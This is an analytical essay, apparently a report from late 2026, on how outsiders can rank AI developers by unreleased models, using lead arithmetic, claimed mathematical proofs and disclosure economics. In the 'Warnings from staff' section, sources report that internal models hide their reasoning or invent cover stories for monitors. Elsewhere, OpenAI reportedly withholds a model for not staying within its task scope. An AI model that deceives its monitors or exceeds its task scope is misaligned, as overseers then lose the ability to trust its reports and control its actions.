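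Staff use is an imperfect starting point because a developer can have a level of capability for some time before its own engineers benefit from it. According to the system card, OpenAI required Astra models to pass alignment tests and then go through a period of restricted use before most employees could have them as coding agents.

### When the hidden order reverses

On the day a developer releases a model that scores R, it has had that level for L months, where L is its internal lead. If its best internal model has been improving by v points a month all that time, that model now scores

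H = R + vL

Suppose Alder (A) leads Birch (B) in public, both have just released a model, and both improve at the same speed. Subtracting one equation from the other gives

H_B − H_A = v(L_B − L_A) − (R_A − R_B)

Birch is ahead in the hidden ranking when this is positive, which happens when

L_B − L_A > (R_A − R_B) / v

Alder's public lead over Birch is 3 points. If both improve by 1.5 points a month, the order reverses when Birch's internal lead is more than 2 months longer than Alder's. Only the difference between the two internal leads matters. The public order still matches the hidden one if both developers hold models back for a year, but not if Alder holds back for a week and Birch for ten weeks.

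In the first table of invented scores, Alder's best model scored 4 points above its best released model, and Birch's scored 11 points above its own. At 1.5 points a month, those gaps equal about 2.7 and 7.3 months of progress. They differ by more than 4.5 months, well over the 2 months needed to reverse the ranking.

The speed of progress also matters. The ECI trend since September 2024 is about 1.2 points a month, but Epoch AI found that an 8-point gap to open-weight models equaled about four months, or about 2 points a month. The table applies all three speeds to the invented developers and to real gaps from September 2026.

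| Public gap | Points | Extra months needed at 1.2 a month | at 1.5 | at 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI behind Anthropic, September 1 | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| Fable 5.1 behind GPT-6 Astra | 2 | 1.7 | 1.3 | 1.0 |
| Birch behind Alder | 3 | 2.5 | 2.0 | 1.5 |
| Google behind Anthropic, September 1 | 5.4 | 4.5 | 3.6 | 2.7 |

At the top, a difference of two or three weeks was enough. For Google to have been ahead of Anthropic, its internal lead would have had to be roughly three to four and a half months longer. (All of this treats the public scores as exact, which they are not; the errors belong in a probability calculation.)

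Both simplifying assumptions can fail. Developers rarely release on the same day, and one that released some time ago has had longer to improve on its public model. Each month since its last release counts the same as an extra month of internal lead. If Alder released yesterday and Birch ten weeks ago, the order of their unreleased models is reversed even if their internal leads are identical. This works against the developer at the top of the public ranking, because it is often the one with the newest model.

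Equal leads preserve the public ranking only if developers also improve at about the same speed, which they may not. Alder's best released model scores 160 and Birch's scores 157. If both companies' unreleased models are four months ahead, and Alder gains 1 point a month while Birch gains 2, Alder's best model scores 160 + 4 = 164 and Birch's scores 157 + 8 = 165.

### The argument that leads are short and alike

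Holding a model back is expensive. A startup founder told Field and colleagues that AI companies need to raise another $20 billion every year and must show investors growing revenue, which a secret model does not bring in. Ten of the 25 interviews contained some version of this argument. Redwood adds that OpenAI could keep GPT-4 back for seven months because the company was far ahead of its competitors, and that it probably couldn't do so now.

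The dated cases fit this fairly well. The quoted figures fall from ten months for o1 and seven for GPT-4 to three and a half for Mythos Preview and possibly less for Astra. The o1 and GPT-4 figures count from less strictly defined starting points, which somewhat exaggerates the fall.

Competition should also make leads similar. A company that sees a rival launch has a strong reason to launch whatever it has ready, which tends to end long leads at about the same time. Safety work may have a similar effect. OpenAI and Anthropic both faced the problem of cyberattacks in 2026 and responded with restricted access and safeguards. If every leading developer meets the same danger at about the same level of capability, their delays will be roughly equal and will cancel out of the reversal condition. On this view, public scores provide nearly all the useful information about how the developers rank.

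The weak point is the assumption that the leads are similar. The leads for Mythos Preview and Astra may have differed by as much as 72 days, which equals about 3.5 points at 1.5 points a month. That is more than the gap between the top four models in the September index, and leads can differ by that much even if competition keeps them all under four months.

### The argument that leads are long and unequal

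The opposing case is that a model may be worth more to its developer in use than on sale. In twelve of the interviews with Field and colleagues, interviewees argued that selling a model that speeds up AI research helps competitors catch up. In ten, they raised the shortage of computing power, because a chip that is serving customers cannot run experiments. One former company researcher suggested that $100,000 of computing might replace $1 million of researchers' salaries. If that is roughly right, a developer would have to charge very high prices for selling access to make more sense than using the model internally.

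Fear of copying comes up in six interviews. A rival can train a cheaper model on a better model's answers, which is called distillation. Redwood thinks makers of open-weight models have probably done a lot of it. One PhD student expected companies to respond by distilling their own best model and selling only the smaller copy. The best model would then stay ahead of anything on sale until a later product caught up with it.

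OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that by mid-August 2026 the company's research staff were running 3.1 working days of AI agent time for every working day of human labour. A developer with a better internal model gets more out of that time. Liberty asks whether this private advantage compounds faster than it spreads, with each unreleased model helping to build the next before competitors have caught up with the last. If so, a long lead would raise v as well as L in the reversal condition. If three months with a better model made Birch 20% faster, it would gain 0.9 points on top of the usual 4.5, a modest gain that it could repeat with every model.

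The evidence for this loop is weaker than the evidence for heavy use. OpenAI itself expects research to speed up by less than its usage figures would imply, because people still choose the ideas and computing power is limited. A researcher had to step in at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. Liberty also concedes that Astra may have arrived too late to help build its successor.

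On this view, leads are unequal because companies have different reasons for holding models back. One may depend on sales while another can be funded by a profitable parent. Accidents also make leads unequal, since they happen to one company at a time.

### What the holds of 2026 did to the leads

One such accident happened at OpenAI over the summer. After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release and kept its largest planned run on hold for longer, according to its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). It restarted a large run on August 28, six days before Astra went on sale. Anthropic was not slowing down broadly during this time.

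A release hold and a training pause have opposite effects on the hidden ranking. Holding back a finished model while research continues lengthens the developer's internal lead. Pausing training stops its best model from improving, so the lead grows in months but not in points. At 1.5 points a month, a complete two-week standstill would have set OpenAI back about 0.7 points. The new monitoring also keeps using computing power, roughly a fifth as much as the work it monitors.

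The new restrictions of August 7 probably slowed OpenAI's best model, Astra, more than they slowed the company. In the week after they took effect, the computing power OpenAI gave to Astra's reinforcement learning fell by 59.2%, but the amount it gave to other models rose by 17.2%, which made up for about 85% of the fall. Those figures imply that Astra had been using about a quarter of the total and that the total fell by only about 2%. Researchers moved to other projects, which may have been less valuable than Astra but presumably still had some value.

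Astra went on sale 27 days after OpenAI announced that it could not rule out the Critical level. This short hold supports the view that competition limits how long any company can wait. But at 1.5 points a month, 27 days of progress is 1.3 points, which is more than Anthropic's public lead over OpenAI of 0.8 points on September 1. A delay of less than a month that affects only one company can therefore make the public order at the top wrong.

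The public ranking may well have been wrong that day. OpenAI already had Astra, which soon scored 166 on the ECI, while Anthropic's Fable 5.1, on sale the same month, scored 164. This doesn't prove that OpenAI was ahead, because Anthropic also had Model 2, which has no public ECI score. The two companies' release delays would not have put Google ahead of them, and if anything Google was further behind than the public scores suggested. The public ranking was probably a fair guide to which companies were in front but a poor guide to their order.

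OpenAI still had a stronger unreleased model after it released Astra. On September 8, five days after the release, it credited a mathematical result to a next-generation model "significantly more capable than GPT-6 Astra". News came on September 29 that OpenAI would not release its next Astra model because the model had not stayed within the scope of its tasks (Kobie, 2026, *OpenAI won't release next Astra model over safety worries*). This kind of fault may take longer to fix than a missing cybersecurity filter, since the developer has to change how the model behaves and then check that the change worked. OpenAI was selling GPT-6.2 Astra by November. If that model is as capable as the one withheld in September, the delay added at most two months to OpenAI's internal lead, and if it is less capable, the lead at that level is still growing.

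## What papers, proofs and demonstrations show about an unreleased model

On September 8, OpenAI credited its next-generation model with solving the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow. It is one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems, each of which carries a $1 million prize from the Clay Mathematics Institute. Nobody outside OpenAI could use the model, but the proof showed that by September 5, when the work finished, OpenAI had a system that could solve the problem at least once.

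A published result sets a lower bound on capability, because it shows that the developer had a system at least that good by the time it was published. Besides the model, the system includes the software that organises the agents, the computing power, and the people who choose the problem and write the instructions. The result does not show how reliable the system is, what it costs to run, whether it is good at anything else, or how often it failed.

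Failed attempts matter because a developer can try many times and publish only the successes. A model with a 1% chance of solving a problem on each attempt has a 95% chance of solving it at least once in 300 independent attempts. A model needs only a 6.7% chance per attempt to have an even chance of solving a problem in ten independent attempts. Under the ECI formula, with a steepness of 0.15, such a model can be about 18 points weaker than one with an even chance in a single attempt, a gap equal to 15 months of progress at 14 points a year.

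Repeated attempts help less than a model's success rate on a single run would suggest, because the model tends to fail on the same problems each time. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4* describes two runs of GPT-5 Pro on 48 problems. The model solved six problems in each run and eight different problems across both. If every problem had been equally hard for it, two runs at that success rate would have solved about 11.

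### What an outsider can check

The table puts the most checkable kind of evidence first.

| Evidence | What an outsider can check | What could explain it besides a better model |
|---|---|---|
| Machine-checked proof | Whether the theorem is true as stated | Expert guidance, heavy computing, special tools, a well-chosen problem, many failures |
| Solutions marked by outside judges | The judges' competence, and the solutions if they are public | All of the above, plus hurried or lenient marking |
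| Benchmark score reported by the developer | Little until the model's release | Best of several runs, a special harness, earlier sight of the questions |
| Staged demonstration | What the audience saw | Rehearsal, tasks picked to suit the model, unseen help |
| Statement by staff | Whether later events bear it out | Hearsay, loyalty, fear, money |

A machine-checked proof is written in a formal language, usually Lean, and a small program called the kernel checks every step. As *An AI-Assisted Formalization of the Poincaré Conjecture* (2026) explains, a proof that passes is certain to establish its statement, and nobody has to read it. People still have to check that the formal statement means what it should.

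A proof checker gives the same result whoever wrote the proof, so an outsider can be almost certain that a theorem is true and still have only the developer's word for which model proved it and how much help the model had. Machine checking also makes brute force more effective, since a developer can run thousands of attempts and use the checker to find one that works. A machine-checked proof may therefore be poor evidence that the model is reliable, even though it is the best evidence that the result is correct.

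Benchmark scores are also limited because the tasks may not resemble real work. METR's *Notes* include a study of recent AI agents' solutions to SWE-bench Verified, a set of software problems with automatic tests. The people who maintain the software would have rejected roughly half of the solutions that passed. A demonstration is weaker evidence still, because the developer picks the tasks and the audience usually can't repeat them. When OpenAI's chief executive reportedly showed Astra to officials in Washington, the public learned only that Astra was ready to demonstrate.

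### From olympiad problems to research

On July 19, 2025, OpenAI announced that an experimental model had solved five of the six problems from that year's International Mathematical Olympiad. That was worth 35 points out of 42, enough for a gold medal. The model worked within the contestants' time limits, without tools or internet access. OpenAI had three former medallists mark the proofs, which it also published.

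When a released model matched OpenAI's result depends on how much help the model is allowed. Within days, Huang and Yang (2025), in *Gemini 2.5 Pro Capable of Winning Gold at IMO 2025*, reported solving five of the six problems with a Google model already on sale, by having it repeatedly check and rewrite its own proofs. The same model had scored only 13 points in a simpler setup run by the testing project MathArena. By late November, anyone could download DeepSeekMath-V2, a specialised model from the Chinese developer DeepSeek, which reported gold-medal performance on the same problems. OpenAI's lead over released models in this field was therefore between a few days and four months. Much of its apparent lead could have come from better software around an ordinary model.

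First Proof, a challenge from early 2026, used ten research problems whose answers their authors had found but never published, whereas olympiad problems have known solutions and take a talented teenager a few hours. OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) presents an internal model's attempts at all ten and acknowledges that correctness is hard to establish without expert review. dig.watch's *OpenAI model revises proof claim* reports that, after feedback from experts, OpenAI considered at least five of the proofs likely to be correct, but one that it had been confident about turned out to be wrong.

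OpenAI's staff had also sometimes told the model to refine or clarify its reasoning, and passed its work to ChatGPT for checking and polishing. The Stack's *OpenAI teases a new model capable of real mathematics research* describes the human prompting as rule-breaking. By July 2026 OpenAI believed that a newer unreleased model could handle such problems with a simple prompting strategy. If so, its models had improved more since February than a count of solved problems would show, because the earlier model had received human help that the newer one didn't need.

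### OpenAI's proofs and the missing denominator

The ten proofs of August 1, 2026 came from an internal version of Astra. OpenAI put their cost at under $2,000 per problem, at the prices customers paid for GPT-5.6 Sol. It did not disclose how many other problems the model had tried and failed to solve, so the proofs don't show how reliable the model was. Ten successes in eleven attempts would make it very reliable, but OpenAI could also easily have afforded a thousand attempts, at up to $2 million in total, in which case the model failed 99% of the time.

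In October, OpenAI published 722 manuscripts by the model behind the Navier–Stokes proof. *OpenAI maths release* (Constantin, 2026) counts them as 372 families of results from about 4,000 attempted problems, or roughly one family for every 11 problems. Nearly every paper came from a single prompt to a single agent. According to OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, an average result took computing equivalent to three hours of ChatGPT Pro thinking.

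Those figures make the October release better evidence about the model than the more famous proofs are. Human steering and enormous amounts of computing explain little of the release's results, and the failure rate is at least roughly known. But OpenAI chose the 4,000 problems, and the computing figure covers only the ones the model solved.

The correctness of the papers is less certain. According to Signal Desk's *‘Pure insanity’* (2026), OpenAI had Lean proofs of 300 main results from 719 manuscripts. Within two days it had revised more than a dozen papers and removed three over a sign error, which would explain the difference between the counts of 722 and 719. An outside paper, *Imaginary quadratic fields of class number at most 2000* (2026), also tested one result by building on it. The paper reuses parts of an OpenAI formal proof unchanged, and its author deliberately relied on the Lean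 version instead of the manuscript's text. Claude Opus 5.5, a released model from a rival of OpenAI, did most of the remaining work on that paper.

The Navier–Stokes proof took far more effort. In a passage quoted by Willison (2026) in *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem*, OpenAI says it heard rumours on September 1 that two Millennium problems had been solved. It then set its internal model to work on all the open Millennium problems and a few others. The agents solved Navier–Stokes in about 88 hours, and GPT-6 Astra took another 17 hours to put the proof into Lean and check it. ClawBeat's *OpenAI's secret model settles a $1M math problem* (2026) puts the number of agents at about 10,000 and the cost at millions of dollars. If all the agents ran for the full 88 hours, they worked for a combined total of about 100 years.

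OpenAI may also have benefited from other people's work. Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, had been working on related problems for almost a year, using Claude and OpenAI's own Codex. They had a breakthrough on August 15. Buckmaster says OpenAI eventually agreed that it sent its first prompt only after information about their work had reached it. He also asked whether OpenAI had trained the model on their Codex sessions. OpenAI replied that the model did not look up user data, but Buckmaster's statement includes no answer about training. OpenAI denies wrongdoing. Even a rumour heard innocently helps a developer choose which problem to give to 10,000 agents.

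A similar question of credit affects OpenAI's proof about Yang–Mills theory, which describes the carriers of the strong nuclear force. The machine-checked proof, released on October 26, establishes that the pure quantum version of the theory is mathematically well defined in four dimensions, which is half of another Millennium problem. A committee of five outside experts accepted the proof in November, but Douglas, Gross and colleagues (2026) found in *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory* that OpenAI had not properly credited the earlier human work it relies on. The system had less to work out itself if more of the argument was already in the literature.

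OpenAI's result on matrix multiplication is less likely to have been borrowed. *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2* (Maier, 2026) describes the proof of November 24 that multiplying two very large n-by-n matrices takes about n^2.25 arithmetic operations and no fewer. Many researchers had expected the exponent to be 2, so the system could not have reached this result by filling in the details of a widely held belief. OpenAI had published the faster multiplication method in October, and outside researchers have since proved independently that it works.

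### The Riemann hypothesis

Alpöge announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis on November 20, 2026, after working with an unreleased research version of Claude. The hypothesis is a claim about where the zeros of a certain function lie, and their location determines how closely mathematicians can estimate the number of primes up to a given size. Alpöge posted the proof as more than 17 million lines of Lean, along with a four-page note that does not contain it.

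Outsiders confirmed the result within a day. *The Referee Was Right, and So Was Lean* (Fukui, 2026) recounts how volunteers rebuilt the archive on their own computers and ran several independently written checkers. On November 21 the Lean FRO, which develops Lean, and the Mathlib Initiative, which supports Lean's main mathematics library, certified the statement and the proof. The formal statement was already in that library, so Alpöge and Claude could not have worded it to suit their argument. By November 25 somebody had rewritten the proof in about 113,000 lines.

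J. L. Nielsen argued that the proof was invalid because some conditions inside the archive are trivially true. *Does a Trivially True Predicate Invalidate a Kernel-Checked Proof?* (2026) addresses that objection with an independent build and an audit of what the proof depends on. Such a condition may be useless, but it generally can't get a false theorem past the kernel, which still checks that every later step follows. It would be a problem only if it made the theorem's own statement meaningless.

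It is harder to tell whether a person or an AI proved the result, although the proof's length is some evidence. Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*, thinks the archive is probably longer than all the Lean code people have ever written. No human team could have produced it in secret, so AI must have written most of it. But a person could still have come up with the idea for the proof.

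The blog post *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a note in which Alpöge describes a partnership with Claude. Alpöge planned to combine two ideas from a simpler setting and steered the work to the right analogous case. After that, Alpöge wrote, "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line". A specialist's choice of direction may help as much as a great deal of extra computing power, and few customers have such a specialist.

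Alpöge's timeline begins on October 6 with a result from OpenAI and ends on November 16, so Anthropic's most famous theorem was built partly on OpenAI's work.

Anthropic reported in August that an unreleased research Claude, asked to take "a real stab" at the Riemann hypothesis, failed to prove it but improved a related result. The model raised the proven minimum share of the zeta function's zeros that satisfy the hypothesis from 41.6% to 67.2%. Axios' *AI is changing math* (2026) adds that this took a day and a half and used about 60 subagents (agents working under another agent) and 31 million output tokens (the small pieces of text that a model writes).

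Three months of improvement in Claude probably explains some of the change from failure in August to success in November. But by November a specialist was choosing the direction, OpenAI had published a useful idea, and Anthropic may have used far more computing power. Grey Enlightenment's *You couldn’t have proved the Riemann hypothesis on a $200/month Claude/GPT plan* (2026) points out that Alpöge did not disclose how much. The only hint of the scale is in Associated Press' *Anthropic worker claims to have solved a Holy Grail of math problems* (2026), which reports that Alpöge's work with AI produced more than 250,000 pages.

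Heavy computing also explains much of Anthropic's computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. Anthropic used about six billion output tokens on it, nearly 200 times as many as for the August result. It describes the internal model it used as roughly comparable to Claude Fable 5.1, which went on sale the same month.

Results also appear later than the capability behind them, so an outsider who dates a capability by its announcement will always date it somewhat late. Alpöge found the proof late on Sunday, November 15, and asked Anthropic's chief executive about announcing it just before the company's stock market debut. The public heard on Friday, a delay of five days that hardly matters in this case.

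### Results in cryptography

On November 30, 2026, Anthropic published four papers on lattice cryptography, a family of methods meant to resist quantum computers. An internal Claude model found the results in all four. One paper describes a new attack, and the other three support the security of some lattice systems. The proof-checking program Lean has checked the proofs. In *Initial Assessment of Anthropic's Findings on Lattice Cryptography*, the Cryptography Incident Review Group (2026), a panel of cryptographers, concluded that the attack does not break the US standards, though it expects the attack to improve. How well these papers demonstrate the model's capability depends on how sound and complete their theorems are.

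On December 5, Anthropic and OpenAI announced in a joint statement that, while testing unreleased models, each had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. Unusually, the public can't see the results. The companies named no algorithms and withheld their methods, since publishing them could help attackers.

The Record (2026), in *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat*, reports that Britain's cybersecurity agency, after a briefing from the US government, confirmed that the discovery is new and valid and concerns algorithms now in use. Without that confirmation, there would be only a statement by two interested companies. The confirmation is roughly equivalent to outside judges marking a solution, except that nobody else can see the solution or the marking. The agency had little reason to flatter two American companies, but it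 confirmed only the mathematics, not how much of the work the models did or what it cost.

According to the announcement, two developers with unreleased models separately reached findings serious enough to announce together. These separate discoveries are mild evidence that the two are close in capability in this field. The evidence would be stronger if they had disclosed when each made its discovery and whether they found the same weaknesses.

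### Warnings from staff

In November 2026, more than two dozen people familiar with internal debates at Anthropic and OpenAI told Mills of Axios that the companies' unreleased models were far more powerful than the released ones, with rapid advances in mathematics, science, cybersecurity and AI research. Many employees no longer believed that their companies could release these models safely. The sources also said that the best internal models sometimes hide their reasoning or invent a cover story for the people monitoring them.

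With that many sources, the story is unlikely to be pure invention. The companies' replies also fit it. Anthropic's spokesperson said that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe" and mentioned a delay to pretraining, while OpenAI's cited new safety requirements that could slow releases. As Mills reports their replies, neither disputed that the models are much stronger, and the proofs also suggest that they are.

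The testimony is much less useful for ranking the two companies. "Far more powerful" could mean 5 points on the ECI or 20. The sources may have heard some of it from each other, so the two dozen accounts may not be independent. People who want a slowdown have a reason to stress the models' danger, and employees with shares have a reason to stress their power. Most importantly, an Anthropic employee can compare Anthropic's internal models with its released ones but normally can't test OpenAI's, and so can say something about the size of the gap at Anthropic but very little about which company is ahead.

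Retellings make this kind of evidence look stronger than it is. A day later, *突发！证明黎曼猜想之后，Anthropic未发布AI模型强到令人恐惧* (2026), an article on the Chinese news portal 凤凰网, repeated the Axios report and added posts by bloggers. One blogger wrote that Anthropic has two new models, that one called Model 5 is especially good, and that the next six months will bring a bigger leap than the one from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4. Most of the article adds no evidence beyond the Axios report. The blogger's forecast has a deadline, so readers can check it in May 2027.

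### Does the harder theorem show who is ahead?

Many people would call the Riemann hypothesis a greater prize than Navier–Stokes, but that implies Anthropic has the better model only if the two companies made similar efforts and are equally willing to publish. There also has to be a fair way to compare the difficulty of the theorems, and mathematics has to be a good guide to everything else.

The efforts clearly differed. OpenAI spent 88 hours and millions of dollars on a set of problems that included the Riemann hypothesis, and announced a solution only to Navier–Stokes. Alpöge's timeline covers nearly six weeks of work on a single approach, with an undisclosed amount of computing. OpenAI's failure in September therefore shows little about what its model could have done in November with a specialist and the same idea. Anthropic's own failure in August shows how quickly such a result goes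 out of date.

The best-supported premise is that developers will publish their models' results, at least for OpenAI and Anthropic and for famous theorems. Both companies announced major results repeatedly between August and November. A company that had proved the Riemann hypothesis would have strong reason to announce it, even if it waited a few days for a share sale. The premise is weaker for lesser results, since OpenAI released hundreds at once and Anthropic only a few. The independent Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence has asked developers to stop testing hard problems on private models, and to publish the prompts, time and computing cost behind each result. If only one of the two companies follows that advice, comparing them by the number of theorems proved will become misleading. The premise is already false in cryptography, where both companies are withholding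 their methods.

Difficulty is hard to compare because a problem that has defeated people for 160 years may not be as hard for a machine that can search differently. Experts' expectations were a poor guide. Williams reports that the mathematician Terence Tao had recently speculated that an AI-assisted proof might come in 2050. OpenAI's October result had also made the problem easier by the time Claude solved it. People may have been getting closer too. Brian Conrey, a specialist on the hypothesis, told the news agency AFP that he doubted any human was about to find such a proof (*Anthropic researcher says AI chatbot Claude solved math’s greatest riddle*, The Straits Times, 2026). But hours after Alpöge's note appeared, Ravi Vakil of Stanford announced a draft of more than 900 pages that Alessandro Maria Masullo had written without AI. Mowshowitz notes that by Masullo's own account it is far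 from ready.

Comparing results on the same problem would avoid some of this. Navier–Stokes nearly allows such a comparison, because Alpöge and Buckmaster announced a stronger result than OpenAI's, on the same day as the Riemann proof. But their announcement came more than two months after OpenAI's solution, which was already public, so even this comparison favours the later result.

The last premise, that skill in mathematics represents skill in other fields, is doubtful even for released models. GPT-6 Astra beat Fable 5.1 in mathematics and lost to it in software engineering. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime writer on the dangers of AI, expects the methods behind the Riemann proof to work for anything that can be definitely tested, including making AI better at building AI. Williams thinks models might solve the hardest problems in mathematics and still struggle to plan a wedding. Both could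 be right, because a wedding plan can't be definitely tested. A lead in mathematics is probably some evidence of a lead in programming or chip design, where a computer can check the attempts, but much weaker evidence of a lead in legal advice or management.

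## What can be inferred from what developers do not publish

OpenAI and Anthropic chose which proofs to announce, and nobody outside the companies knows everything they left out. Selective disclosure means publishing some results and withholding others, which gives outsiders an unrepresentative sample. An observer can discount the results a developer publishes and also ask why it hasn't published others. Economists have studied why people withhold information since around 1980, mostly in the case of salesmen and company managers, and their models apply fairly directly to AI developers.

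### Why silence can mean weakness

Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, imagined a salesman who knows several facts about a product and wants the buyer to purchase as much as possible. The salesman may hide a fact but cannot misstate one, because the buyer can check it. Talking is free, and the buyer can tell when the salesman is holding something back. Milgrom proved that the salesman will then reveal everything that matters to the buyer. Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, made what Milgrom describes as essentially the same argument.

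Suppose developers' capabilities are spread evenly from 0 to 100, and each wants outsiders to think as highly of it as possible. If none published results, outsiders would assume that each was average, at 50, so every developer above 50 would gain by publishing. Those still silent would then average 25, so every developer above 25 would gain by publishing. The cut-off would keep halving, a process economists call unravelling, until only a developer at 0 had no reason to publish.

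Milgrom's proof is shorter. The salesman can always show everything, so the buyer's opinion of the product never ends up below the truth. A rational buyer's opinions are also right on average, so if they are never too low, they can't be too high either.

Real audiences are more trusting than Milgrom's buyer. *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* (Jin, Luca and Martin, 2021) describes a laboratory game in which senders revealed private information when it was favourable and withheld it when it was not. Many receivers were not sceptical enough about what was withheld, at least until they had repeated feedback, and on average the senders predicted this accurately. A weak developer that keeps quiet may therefore be right to expect that readers won't be sceptical enough of its silence.

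### Why strong developers may be silent too

Publishing is rarely free. A developer may have to pay for careful tests, and it may give rivals useful information. Bertomeu, Cheynel and Hu (2026), in *Random Disclosure Costs*, reduce the problem to one equation. If x is a developer's capability, c is its cost of publishing, in the same points, and P is outsiders' estimate of a silent developer, then

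P = the average x of all developers for which x < P + c

If capability is spread evenly from 0 to 100 and publishing has a cost of 10 on the same scale, developers stay silent when their capability is below P + 10, where P is the capability outsiders assume a silent developer has. The silent developers' average is then (P + 10)/2. Outsiders are right on average only if this equals P, which happens when P is 10, so developers publish if they are above 20. A developer at exactly 20 does equally well either way, since publishing earns it a reputation of 20 at a cost of 10, and silence earns it a reputation of 10 at no cost. The cut-off is always twice the cost, so at a cost of 50 nobody publishes. Silence is still a sign of weakness in this model, but a less strong one than if publishing had no cost.

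The inference can fail badly if the penalty for publishing rises with capability. Suppose the penalty is 10 points for developers below 80 but 60 points for those at 80 or above, because their results would help attackers or competitors. The strongest fifth then stay silent, which raises outsiders' estimate of a silent developer to 44. Developers below 54 also stay silent, because publishing would not raise outsiders' estimate of them by enough to offset the penalty. Only those between 54 and 80 publish, so an outsider who ranked developers by their published results would place the middle of the field above the strongest fifth.

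Dye (1985), in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, asked why managers would withhold information even when releasing it would not help a competitor. The explanation now associated with Dye is that outsiders can't tell whether a manager has any information to release, so silence looks the same as ignorance, as *Information Divergence and Endogenous Evolution of Asymmetric Information* (2026) summarises it. An AI developer might have nothing to release because it has not run a certain test, or has no new model to run it on. If scores are spread evenly from 0 to 100, and outsiders assume that a silent developer would have the average score of all silent developers, then even if only one developer in ten has no result, those scoring below about 24 look better by staying silent.

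| Situation | Who stays silent | Best estimate for a silent developer |
|---|---|---|
| Publishing is free | Only a developer at 0 | 0 |
| Publishing costs 10 | Below 20 | 10 |
| Publishing costs 10, but 60 for developers at 80 or above | Below 54, and 80 or above | 44 |
| Publishing is free, but 1 in 10 has no result | Below 24, and those with no result | 24 |
| Publishing is free, but half have no result | Below 41, and those with no result | 41 |

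Bertomeu and colleagues treat all these cases as versions of one model, in which each developer privately knows its own cost of publishing. A developer with no result to publish has an infinite cost. They also fitted the model to managers' earnings forecasts and found that managers volunteer a good deal of bad news, which a single fixed cost can't explain. Costs evidently vary between companies in ways outsiders can't see, so a silent developer is not necessarily weaker than one that publishes.

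It helps to ask whether a developer is withholding a model, a method or a score, because releasing each carries different risks. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues, 2026) explains that Anthropic restricted Claude Mythos Preview because general access would have sped up attacks on major operating systems and browsers. Yet Anthropic published detailed benchmark results for the same model. A score is almost useless to an attacker, so danger justifies withholding a model or a method far better than it justifies withholding a score. Competition is a better reason to withhold a score, as Pachocki admitted when he published OpenAI's internal measurements.

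### The missing physics papers and the missing missiles

In early 1942 Georgy Flyorov, a young Soviet physicist serving in the air force, looked through foreign physics journals in a library in Voronezh. He hoped to find responses to a discovery he and Konstantin Petrzhak had made two years earlier, that uranium nuclei sometimes split without any outside cause. He found none. Papers on nuclear fission had almost disappeared from American and British journals, and the leading specialists no longer published on the subject. Flyorov concluded that the Americans were secretly working on a bomb, and in April he wrote to Stalin to urge a Soviet project.

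Flyorov was right. American physicists had begun holding back papers on fission in 1940. Soviet spies had sent home similar news, so it is unclear how much his letter mattered. The inference worked because physicists had been publishing eagerly on fission and stopped while the subject was still new and exciting. War work on radar could explain a general decline in physics papers, but not so easily the near-disappearance of one topic. Still, the missing papers showed only that there was probably a project, not how far it had got, and in April 1942 nobody had yet achieved a nuclear chain reaction.

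American officials overestimated how many long-range missiles the Soviet Union would build. After the Soviets launched the first satellite in 1957, US intelligence estimated that the Soviet Union could have as many as 500 intercontinental missiles within a few years. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, boasted that factories were turning missiles out like sausages. John F. Kennedy campaigned for president in 1960 partly on closing this "missile gap". By September 1961, satellites had photographed much of the Soviet Union, and the estimate fell to between 10 and 25 launchers. The real number was about four, and the United States was far ahead.

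Unravelling would have correctly implied that the Soviet Union had few missiles. A country with 500 of them that wanted to frighten its rival could have shown some in a parade or a mass test. Khrushchev's boasts did not count as disclosure, because Milgrom's argument requires claims that the audience can check. Showing missiles was risky, since a photograph might have helped American bombers find them. But that risk would have been greatest for a country with only four, which could lose them all in one raid.

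Whether silence suggests strength or weakness depends on how often each kind of developer would be silent. For two rivals, Bayes' rule gives

odds that Birch is ahead, after its silence = odds before × P(silence if ahead) / P(silence if behind)

If a developer would stay silent 90% of the time when ahead and 30% of the time when behind, its silence triples the odds that it is ahead. If the percentages are reversed, its silence cuts those odds to a third of what they were. If they are equal, its silence doesn't change the odds.

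### Google DeepMind's papers

In April 2025 the Financial Times reported, based on interviews with current and former researchers, that Google DeepMind had made it harder for its staff to publish. The company had introduced a six-month embargo on "strategic" papers about generative AI, and researchers often had to persuade several colleagues that a paper should be published. Former researchers said that DeepMind was most reluctant to release work that competitors could exploit or that made its Gemini models look worse than others.

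A missing paper may contain a discovery that DeepMind wants to keep, which would suggest it is ahead, or a comparison that Gemini lost, which would suggest it is behind. If both are common, the ratio in Bayes' rule is close to 1, and an outsider should change the ranking very little when DeepMind publishes fewer papers. DeepMind used to publish a lot and became quieter, as in the case Flyorov noticed, but the reported rules already explain the change. Because of those rules, a method in a new DeepMind paper may well be at least six months old inside the company, and the models built with it may already be on sale.

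The embargo does less to explain why a developer would stay silent about results that reveal no method. A developer can announce that its model proved a theorem and publish the proof without explaining how it trained the model. If Google had a mathematical model as strong as the ones OpenAI and Anthropic used in autumn 2026, it would have had the same reasons to announce a proof of a famous theorem. Failing to announce one would therefore be better evidence that Google was behind than failing to publish papers, though it would be evidence only about mathematics.

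### Safe Superintelligence

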